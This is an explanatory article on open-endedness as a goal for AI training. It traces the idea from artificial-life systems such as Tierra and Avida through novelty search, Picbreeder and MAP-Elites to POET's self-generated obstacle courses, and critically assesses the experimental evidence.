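# Open-endedness as a goal for AI training, and its safety implications

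## What open-ended means, and its origins in artificial life

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new things indefinitely. The usual example is biological evolution, which still produces new forms of life after about four billion years. Other examples are science, technology, law and music. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a design, a program or a behaviour, and the observer is the person or model that tries to predict what comes next. Some researchers want AI training to become open-ended so that AI can go beyond what people already know. Others worry about safety, since nobody can list in advance what such a system will produce.

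Most AI training, by contrast, ends when it reaches a goal. In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, in response to data. The designer first sets an objective, such as the share of photographs the program labels correctly, and training stops once that score is high enough or no longer rises. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this approach directed search. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that developers train on broad data, typically to predict the next piece of text, and then use for many tasks. Reinforcement learning is a form of directed search for agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned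 a high reward.

An evolutionary algorithm borrows its method from biology. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and copies them with small random changes (variation). The copies resemble their parents (inheritance), and better candidates leave more copies (selection). Engineers usually run such an algorithm as directed search, with a formula that scores each candidate. Natural evolution has no such formula. Organisms only have to survive and reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this requirement seems unrelated to intelligence, yet it led to human intelligence.

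In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) distinguish between two meanings of "end", a stopping point and a purpose. A system stuck in a repeating cycle runs forever but produces nothing new. A roll of the dice has no purpose, but it is over in a moment. Biological evolution has neither a stopping point nor a purpose, and the group set out to define this combination.

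### Tierra and Avida

Artificial life is the field that tries to build systems with the properties of living things, mostly in software. Open-ended evolution became one of its main problems during the 1990s. Researchers at the field's seventh conference agreed on a list of 14 open problems, and Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) counts about six that relate directly or indirectly to open-ended evolution.

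*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described one of the first attempts to produce open-ended evolution. Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, considered a system living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Ray argued that most evolutionary simulations were not capable of it because the programmer had fixed the possible genes and the selection criterion in advance.

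Ray's own system, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for processor time and memory, much as organisms compete for energy and space. The simulator occasionally flipped bits at random, mostly during copying. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to remove programs, mainly old ones and those that made many errors. Ray used a simulated machine partly for safety, because he feared that programs evolving in the code of real computers might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

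Parasites appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions. The ancestral program finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns, and flipping one particular bit turns the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. They can still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's code but not from running it.

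*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the arms race that followed, which Ray had not designed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and then a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. Next came hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only in clusters, by passing control from neighbour to neighbour, until cheats of 27 instructions settled between them and captured control as it passed. All this took about a billion executed instructions. A program from the end of a longer run had evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use to save time.

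Ray described these communities as showing open-ended evolution, but the longer runs are less convincing. In runs that favoured neither long nor short programs, populations stayed near the ancestral size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to sizes of about 400 to 800 instructions, and Ray never saw them move on to another range. New variants did keep appearing, and several days of recording found over 29,000 self-copying types. One run that favoured long programs produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. But length is a poor guide to invention, since Standish measured the complexity of Tierran organisms in a run that favoured no particular size and found that they grew longer without growing more complex.

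In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish suggests that this may be because Tierra takes its mutations from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program. The complexity of a sequence is closely related to the length of the shortest program that produces it, so Tierra's starting state limits the complexity of the whole system. The same reasoning would apply to any artificial world that takes in no randomness from outside.

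Avida, a later system that took ideas from Tierra, gives more processor time to programs that can perform certain computations. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, credit it with a landmark result, the evolution of complex behaviours from simpler ones. Avida's developers also measured a rise over time in the information content of the fittest organisms. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* recounts this finding but argues that, because Avida's organisms do not interact directly, the experimenters have to supply tasks, such as computing a logical operation, to keep evolution from stagnating. If that is right, Avida's organisms will stop evolving new abilities once they can perform all the tasks supplied.

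### Comparing artificial evolution with the fossil record

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, a measure that can be used to judge whether a system has stopped producing novelty. Bedau, Snyder and Packard used it in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998) to compare an artificial world with life on Earth.

The method assumes that an innovation matters if it lasts. The researcher chooses a unit, or component, such as a genotype (one particular genetic sequence) or a family of species, and attaches a counter to each. The counter $a_i(t)$ rises by one for every time step in which component $i$ exists, so it records the component's age. From the counters come these statistics:

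- Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present at time $t$.
- Mean activity, $\bar{A}_{cum}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)$, is the average age of those components.
- New activity, $A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$, counts only components in a narrow band of ages, $a_0$ to $a_1$. These have lasted just long enough to suggest that they are useful.

A component can also last by luck, so the group paired each simulation with a "neutral shadow", which has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but in which chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and die. Only activity beyond that of the shadow counts as adaptation. The group found that every system it examined fell into one of three classes. "Unbounded" here means that a statistic keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

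| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | Echo at extreme mutation rates; all neutral shadows |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interaction |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is an artificial world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the frequency of interaction and the resources agents needed to stay alive over their whole workable range, and diversity stayed bounded. In two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals, diversity kept growing. They suspected that no existing artificial system would match the fossil data.

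The comparison is not quite even. The fossils have no neutral shadow, so the group assumed that any family that left fossils had been well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which may exaggerate the growth in diversity.

A later world, Geb, did qualify as unbounded, and in 2014 it was still the only one that had. Yet Soros and Stanley remark that no scientist thinks any artificial system reproduces the full inventiveness of nature, and Banzhaf and colleagues think the gap between nature and the systems that pass the test raises doubts about the test itself. Bedau and colleagues admitted from the start that researchers must decide what the components are before counting them, so the statistics do not directly register a new kind of component. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms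 in Random Boolean Networks*, also object that components can take on new functions over time, which a count of their age leaves out. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, still called open-ended systems a goal that artificial life had not achieved.

### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

These worlds had variation, inheritance and selection, so something else must have been missing. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, accepts the three ingredients as sufficient only for a limited type of evolution. Soros and Stanley had already proposed four further conditions. They hold that each is necessary, and leave open whether all four together are enough:

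1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, an organism has to develop and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
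4. The way the system represents individuals must not put a ceiling on their size and complexity.

Fitness is missing from the list on purpose. Nobody knows beforehand which discoveries will lead to further ones, so a system that ranks individuals by fitness may eliminate a promising lineage.

Soros and Stanley built a two-dimensional world, Chromaria, to satisfy all four conditions. Each of its coloured creatures starts at the centre and gets one attempt to "plant" itself at a spot whose colours match its own body. If it succeeds, it stays there permanently and may reproduce. At first only the coloured border offers a match, but each planted creature adds its colours to the world, creating new sites for others. Soros and Stanley produced the starting creatures' behaviour using novelty search, which rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour.

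In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, so no new planting sites could arise. Over 50,000 reproductions, the population spread and diversified in all ten standard runs and in none of the ten control runs. In one version of the world, the average variance in the creatures' positions along their paths was 1,273 in the standard runs and 380 in the controls. In the other version, it was 1,579 in the standard runs and 625 in the controls. This supports the condition about new opportunities, although the design nearly guarantees the result, because creatures that cannot sense each other have only the original scenery to match. Soros and Stanley did not test the other conditions in this experiment, and runs of this length cannot show that Chromaria would never level off as Tierra did.

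### What counts as new, and whether anyone can measure it

Most definitions of open-endedness are based on either novelty or complexity. Banzhaf and colleagues judged continual novelty to be necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and continual growth in complexity to be sufficient but not necessary. They kept novelty as the basis and classified it by how much of the description of a system has to change. A researcher's model of a system lists its kinds of parts and their properties. The meta-model is the set of concepts the researcher uses to build that model.

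- Variation is novelty within the model. A finch's beak grows longer, or the price of an existing product changes.
- Innovation changes the model. A new species joins an ecosystem, or a new product enters the economy.
- Emergence changes the meta-model. Single cells form the first multicellular organisms, and the description needs a new level of organisation.

Only innovation and emergence count as open-ended. A car changes all the time, but these changes are only variation because its set of parts stays the same. How a change is classified depends heavily on how the researcher describes the system. An extinction is variation if the researcher keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, but it can be innovation if the researcher deletes the species.

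The group also doubts that any physical system can stay open-ended forever. If every entity consists of $m$ entities from the level below, then one entity at level $k$ contains $m^k$ of the most basic ones, so the molecules or computer memory needed grow exponentially with the number of levels. The group therefore distinguishes systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are effectively open-ended, which produce a sufficient number of open-ended events.

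Existing criteria for open-endedness may be too easy to meet. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness*, discusses a claim by Hintze that one simple evolving program satisfies every requirement anyone had proposed. If Hintze is right, either open-endedness is easy to achieve or the requirements are incomplete.

Stepney and Hickinbotham raised a more basic doubt in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024). As Lorantos and Spector relay the argument in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure that researchers define beforehand. Emergence is the obvious case, because it changes the concepts on which a measure rests. Bedau and colleagues had expected such events to leave indirect traces. For example, statistics on cell types would show a burst of activity when multicellular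 life began. Such traces help only if the old components still matter after the change.

Stepney and Hickinbotham would rather researchers study the mechanisms behind open-endedness than simply try to quantify it. López-Díaz and colleagues agree, but also offer a measure, which they tried on simulated networks of on-off switches. The measure is high when a network moves between several long-lasting cycles of activity and zero when it settles into one. They concede that because their version fixes the variables in advance, it cannot by itself capture evolution in which the relevant variables change.

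In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They think an observer outside the system can measure open-endedness by trying to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The result depends heavily on the choice of observer, since people and models differ in what they can predict and what is worth learning for them. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) builds on this approach but starts from the premise that the field still lacks a rigorous definition.

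## 2008–2015: searching for novelty instead of a goal

Artificial worlds such as Tierra rewarded survival and reproduction, and their designers hoped that novelty would follow. In most of these worlds, novelty eventually stopped appearing. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, rewarded novelty directly. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) presented their method, novelty search, as a simple route to open-ended evolution. They also meant it to solve a practical problem in machine learning called deception.

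Deception occurs when the steps that raise a score do not lead to the goal. Directed search assumes that a candidate with a higher score is closer to a solution, which is often false. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the wearer has to push their fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards. A search that accepts only improvements would never take that step and would stay at a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best available.

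Pushing the fingers together is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable without resembling it. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time, so a problem can be deceptive for one algorithm and easy for another. Engineers already tried to cope with deception by keeping the population diverse or by training their systems on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that a diverse population still follows the misleading score, and that a designer must already know the stepping stones to write the series of tasks.

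### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. The program tests each new candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares this behaviour with those of the current population and of the archive, a permanent collection of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score $\rho$ of a candidate $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

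$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

4. Candidates with high novelty scores leave more offspring.
5. Any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, $\rho_{min}$, joins the archive.

The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, so that it can stop, but this check does not affect which candidates reproduce. In the 2008 experiments, $k$ was 15 and the threshold started at 3.0. The threshold fell by 5% if no candidate entered the archive during 2,500 tests and rose by 20% if more than four did.

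A small example shows how the score differs from an objective. Suppose that three earlier robots stopped along the foot of a wall, at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 0), and that the goal lies just behind the wall at (1, 2). Three new robots, P, Q and R, then finish their runs. With $k = 2$, and with each new robot compared only with the earlier three, the scores are:

| Robot | Stopped at | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty score | Distance to goal |
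|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Q | (3, −4) | 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| R | (0, −8) | 8 and 8.5 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Directed search would give P the most offspring, although P is stuck at the same wall as its predecessors, while novelty search would give R the most. With a threshold of 3.0, Q and R also enter the archive, which changes the scores of later robots. A robot that stops at (0, −7) would have scored 7.3 against the original three. Now its nearest neighbours are R, at a distance of 1, and Q, at 4.2, so it scores only 2.6 and stays out of the archive. Without an archive, the population could keep returning to places it had already visited.

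Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search doesn't have to try every program, because countless different programs stop at the same spot in a maze, which leaves far fewer behaviours than programs. They also combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units with weighted connections. NEAT starts with very small networks and adds units and connections by mutation. Simple behaviours therefore tend to appear first, and once they run out, only more complex ones are new.

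### The maze and walking experiments

In the maze experiments, a simulated robot had 400 time steps to reach a goal. Six sensors measured the distance to obstacles and four indicated the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley designed two maps with dead ends that led towards the goal. On the hard map, robots had to explore places far from the goal before they could reach it. They ran NEAT with three kinds of score: closeness to the goal at the end of the run, novelty of the stopping place, and a random number. For each combination of map and score, they did 40 runs of up to 250,000 tests, keeping all other settings the same.

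| | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium map: runs that reached the goal | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium map: average tests needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
| Hard map: runs that reached the goal | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random. NEAT already protects diversity in the structure of its networks, and that did not help.

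However, the result depends on a poor objective. The score measured straight-line distance to the goal and ignored the walls. If it had measured the remaining route through the corridors, it would not have drawn the search into dead ends. A commenter on a GreaterWrong book review similarly noted that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, solves mazes efficiently if it has a good estimate of the remaining distance. That is true of mazes, but someone has to be able to supply the estimate. Lehman and Stanley's argument is about problems for which nobody can, which they expect to be common when the goal is ambitious.

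Walking was a harder test. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Random controllers fall over, and so do nearly all slight variations of them, so distance is a poor guide at first. A controller that starts to move the legs rhythmically, as walking requires, may fall sooner than one that simply lunges forward. To describe each controller's behaviour, Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second.

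Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for objective-based search, which rewarded distance. The longest walks were 13.7 metres and 6.8 metres respectively. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with a gait of fewer than four steps. Novelty search's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

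The walking experiment did not cleanly compare novelty with an objective. The novelty score used the robot's position at every second, whereas the objective used only the distance at the end. Lehman and Stanley defend this difference by arguing that adding the earlier positions to the objective would have favoured a particular style of walking. The two scores also rewarded much the same thing once some robots could walk, because on open ground a robot that walks further than all its predecessors also ends up far from where they stopped.

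### Picbreeder

Novelty search needs a formula for measuring difference, but Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group opened in August 2007, used human taste instead. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and the software mutated these to make the next set (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). A small neural network generated each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour, and NEAT made these networks larger over time. Users could publish an image they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

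By August 2010, the site had more than 7,500 published images, including faces, animals, landscapes and planets. Users had bred 88.1% of them from an earlier published image. The average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average image had 151 generations of ancestors. Few people would have had the patience to breed images for that long alone.

Picbreeder images that users rated highly also tended to have more highly rated offspring. The 763 images in the top-rated category had an average of 0.37 top-rated offspring, compared with 0.09 for all images. These figures imply that about 37% of top-rated images had a top-rated parent, although top-rated images made up only a tenth of the collection. Ratings were therefore somewhat useful as a guide, though part of the effect may come from the front page, which displayed the favourites and so led more users to breed from them. But if the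 site had kept only its top-rated images, it would have lost the parents of most of its later favourites.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to breed six Picbreeder images again, this time on purpose. They used the same software but replaced the human with a score for resemblance to the target, based on the brightness of each pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. They raised the population from 15 images to 150 and did 20 runs for each target, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

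| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | none |

The ancestors of the Skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had kept these images because they found them attractive, but a score for resemblance to a skull would have ranked them low. Woolley and Stanley therefore argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search worse. Even in the successful runs, the networks that reproduced the Crescent had 26 connections on average, compared with seven in the original, because the search had matched the picture piece by piece.

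The contrast arises partly because Picbreeder's users only had to find something interesting, whereas the automated search had to find one particular image. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a person who set out to breed the Skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. They see this as support for their view, since it means the users had no special skill at breeding towards a goal. It also means the experiment compares an easy task with a very hard one.

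The search method is also part of the explanation. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image and let evolution adjust only the strengths of its five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Kumar, Clune and colleagues later reproduced the Skull exactly by conventional training towards the image (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025), although the trained network's internal structure was very different from the evolved one's. So the Skull is deceptive for NEAT, but another algorithm can reach it with the image as its objective.

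### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended these findings to science, education and art. They treat achievement as a search through a space of possibilities, as when a painter searches the set of all possible images for a masterpiece. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious result do not resemble it, so anyone who judges intermediate results by how close they seem to the goal will throw away the ones that matter. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, an earlier chapter, adds that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score gives about how to reach it. Stanley and Lehman instead recommend collecting whatever is new and interesting and letting later discoveries build on it. Stanley told a workshop in 2014 that innovative processes preserve stepping stones for their own sake.

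The GreaterWrong review illustrates this with vacuum tubes, which were essential to the first electronic computers but came out of research on electricity and radio. Someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago would probably not have started with them.

The example supports a weaker claim than the title of the book suggests. Radio engineers had goals, and so did the people who later built computers from their tubes, but no single goal governed all this work from the start. The abstract of *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes this more careful claim, that technology, mathematics and art have no "unified fixed goal". Similarly, some Picbreeder users arrived with a picture in mind, and only the site as a whole had no target. Even if a society should pursue many different goals, it doesn't follow that its members should have none.

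Stanley and Lehman accept that setting a goal works for modest aims, such as a better golf swing, but expect it to fail for ambitious ones. It is hard to tell the two apart in advance. A goal that looks remote may be one step away from something that already exists, as the computer was once engineers had reliable vacuum tubes. Historical examples cannot settle how often undirected exploration succeeds, because people remember the successes. Picbreeder's statistics similarly leave out the breeding sessions that users abandoned.

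Novelty search still depends on the designer's judgement, because someone has to decide which differences count. In Lehman and Stanley's tests on the hard maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs when they described each robot by where it stopped, but in only 11 when they described it by its distance from the goal. Robots that stopped at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal then counted as identical, so the search no longer rewarded some of the stepping stones. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and ignored differences within a square, the search still succeeded but took about three times as long. Stopping places were a good description because the task was to get to a place, but a designer may have no such clue for a problem that nobody understands yet.

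A large space of possible behaviours causes trouble when novelty is too easy to find. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then reached the goal in 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search in 2. In the closed maze, a robot had to learn to steer around walls before it could stop anywhere new, whereas in the open one it only had to change direction slightly. Lengthening the behaviour description did little harm. Novelty search did about as well when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions for each robot, a description of 400 numbers. They suggest this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and erratic routes usually require complicated ones.

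Even in a closed maze, novelty search could keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places forever. Lehman and Stanley concede that people would find most of these robots uninteresting. In Banzhaf and colleagues' terms, the robots are variation without innovation, so a high novelty score does not by itself make a process open-ended.

Optimisation, meanwhile, has a strong record on hard problems. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, mention that search algorithms have designed antennas that NASA flew in space and electronic circuits good enough to patent. More recently, language models improved enormously from GPT-2 to GPT-4, mainly through more training on the simple objective of predicting text. A defender of the stepping-stone argument could answer that nobody scored these models on translation or programming during that training, so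 those abilities were by-products. But steady pursuit of one measurable objective still produced them, which counts against any general claim that objectives block ambitious results.

### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley pointed out that novelty search has no tendency to improve a solution once it has found one, and suggested using an objective to refine its discoveries. They never claimed that it was better than directed search in general. They soon developed an algorithm that gave each candidate one score for novelty and another for outperforming the 15 candidates that behaved most like it. Mouret and Clune recount that Lehman and Stanley compared the alternative, a single contest for the highest performance, to a race between butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers, which would reward the fastest animal but give no credit to an unusually fast butterfly.

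This approach became known as quality diversity. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, describes its aim as finding the best solution in each behavioural niche. The best-known algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune give these steps:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which solutions should differ, such as height and weight.
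2. The user divides the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells, for example one for tall, light robots.
3. The program generates random solutions, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a copy of the solution there with random changes, and tests the copy.
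5. It places the copy in whichever cell matches the copy's own features, provided that the cell is empty or the copy performs better than the current occupant.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time or meets another stopping condition.

The grid is both the archive and the population. A heavy, slow robot survives as long as no other robot in its cell is faster, and its descendants may end up in very different cells. This lets the search use stepping stones without anyone identifying them. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four randomly chosen solutions and found that the lineages often moved long distances across the grid.

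In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, a neural network had to decide whether patterns of interest appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found better networks than the ordinary algorithm, which searched only for the best one. Mouret and Clune described these data as preliminary and planned to repeat all the experiments.

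In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave the method a more practical test, on a six-legged robot that recovered from injury. The robot's gait depended on 36 numbers. They used MAP-Elites to find the fastest gait for each pattern of leg use, defined by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, the grid had 15,625 cells. The search tested 40 million gaits in simulation, which took about two weeks on one computer, and filled roughly 13,000 cells.

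Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot without telling the program what was wrong. The robot first tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. If the gait was slower than predicted, the program lowered its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It then chose another gait to try, based on both the predicted speed and how uncertain that prediction was. It stopped when a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. The table compares the median speed after this process with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait.

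| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found after trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its normal length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. The grid was essential. When Cully and colleagues applied the same kind of trial-and-error learning directly to the 36 numbers, it found no working gait. A search for one best gait would have left the robot with no alternatives once that gait failed. The gaits that worked after the damage were in the grid because they were different as well as fast.

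Cully and colleagues also tested how much success depends on the designer's choice of features. They drew six features at random from a list of 63, and the results stayed much the same. This suggests that the features don't need to be chosen very carefully, though people had written the list with a walking robot in mind.

MAP-Elites still needs a very large number of tests, as Mouret notes, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Twelve features with five values each would make 244 million cells. The grid also limits novelty. Once every cell that can be filled holds the best possible solution, there is nothing left to find, because the user has fixed the task and the features. POET, a 2019 system, loosened this restriction by generating new tasks while training agents to solve them.

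## From 2019: training systems that generate their own tasks

In machine learning, people usually choose the problem and have to choose another once programs have solved it. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could invent problems as well as solve them, as biological evolution does.

Minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published in 2017, had already tried this with mazes. It evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Over a run, the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them. But nothing pushes a network to get better at a maze it has already solved. The algorithm also discards any maze that no current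 network can solve, even if a network could learn to solve it with a little training. POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, instead trains its agents on each problem and keeps problems that look learnable.

### How POET works

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. Each walker is a small neural network that receives 24 numbers, including readings from ten distance sensors, and moves four joints. It earns points for going forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A short list of numbers describes each course's stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs, and ground roughness. A course counts as solved when its walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

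Every course has its own walker. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals, the program copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes the numbers in each copy slightly, for example by adding 0.2 to the height of the stumps. The new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. The program tests that walker on the new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. A lower score suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher one that it is too easy.
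3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, scored as in novelty search, by comparing each course's numbers with those of its five nearest neighbours, past or present.
4. Starting with the most novel course, it tries all the existing walkers, gives the course the best one and repeats the difficulty test. Courses that pass join the population until a quota is full. If there are then too many courses, the oldest go into an archive.
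5. In every round, the program trains each walker on its own course. It tries 512 random variations of the network and shifts the network's parameters towards the variations that scored well, a method called evolution strategies.
6. At regular intervals, it tries every walker on every other course, both unchanged and after one step of training there. If a visiting walker beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

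The final step, transfer, lets training on one course serve as a stepping stone to better performance on another. In one run, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle in a crouch. After 400 rounds, the system made a copy of the flat course with small stumps, where crouching made the walker stumble. The walker there eventually learned to stand up and jump, and in round 1,175 a copy of it replaced the croucher on the flat course. With further training it scored 349, whereas the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. About half of all such attempts to find a better walker for a course succeeded.

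### Could simpler training solve the same courses?

To find out whether POET's roundabout method was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using evolution strategies, as POET does. They chose three courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and did five training runs on each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to stop at the first serious obstacle, since falling carried a 100-point penalty and standing still carried none.

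Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-made curriculum, or order of training tasks. It began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings a small step towards those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. They graded each target course by how many of three thresholds it met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often succeeded on courses that met one threshold, but failed to match POET on those that met two or three.

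Both comparisons favour POET, because the targets were courses it had already solved. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, POET can't be relied on to reach a particular course chosen in advance. The attempt to breed Picbreeder's Skull on purpose had the same problem. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, excluding what POET used on the rest of its population. Still, the experiment shows that a standard method can fail on a solvable course when it aims directly for that course. Another control suggests that transfer was important, since POET never solved a course that met all three thresholds in three runs without it.

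### Enhanced POET and a measure of continuing novelty

The original POET could not produce new courses indefinitely, because its courses had a maximum gap width and stump height. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network, like those behind Picbreeder's images, that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As these networks grow, the landscapes develop from flat ground or plain slopes into shapes as intricate as the networks can produce.

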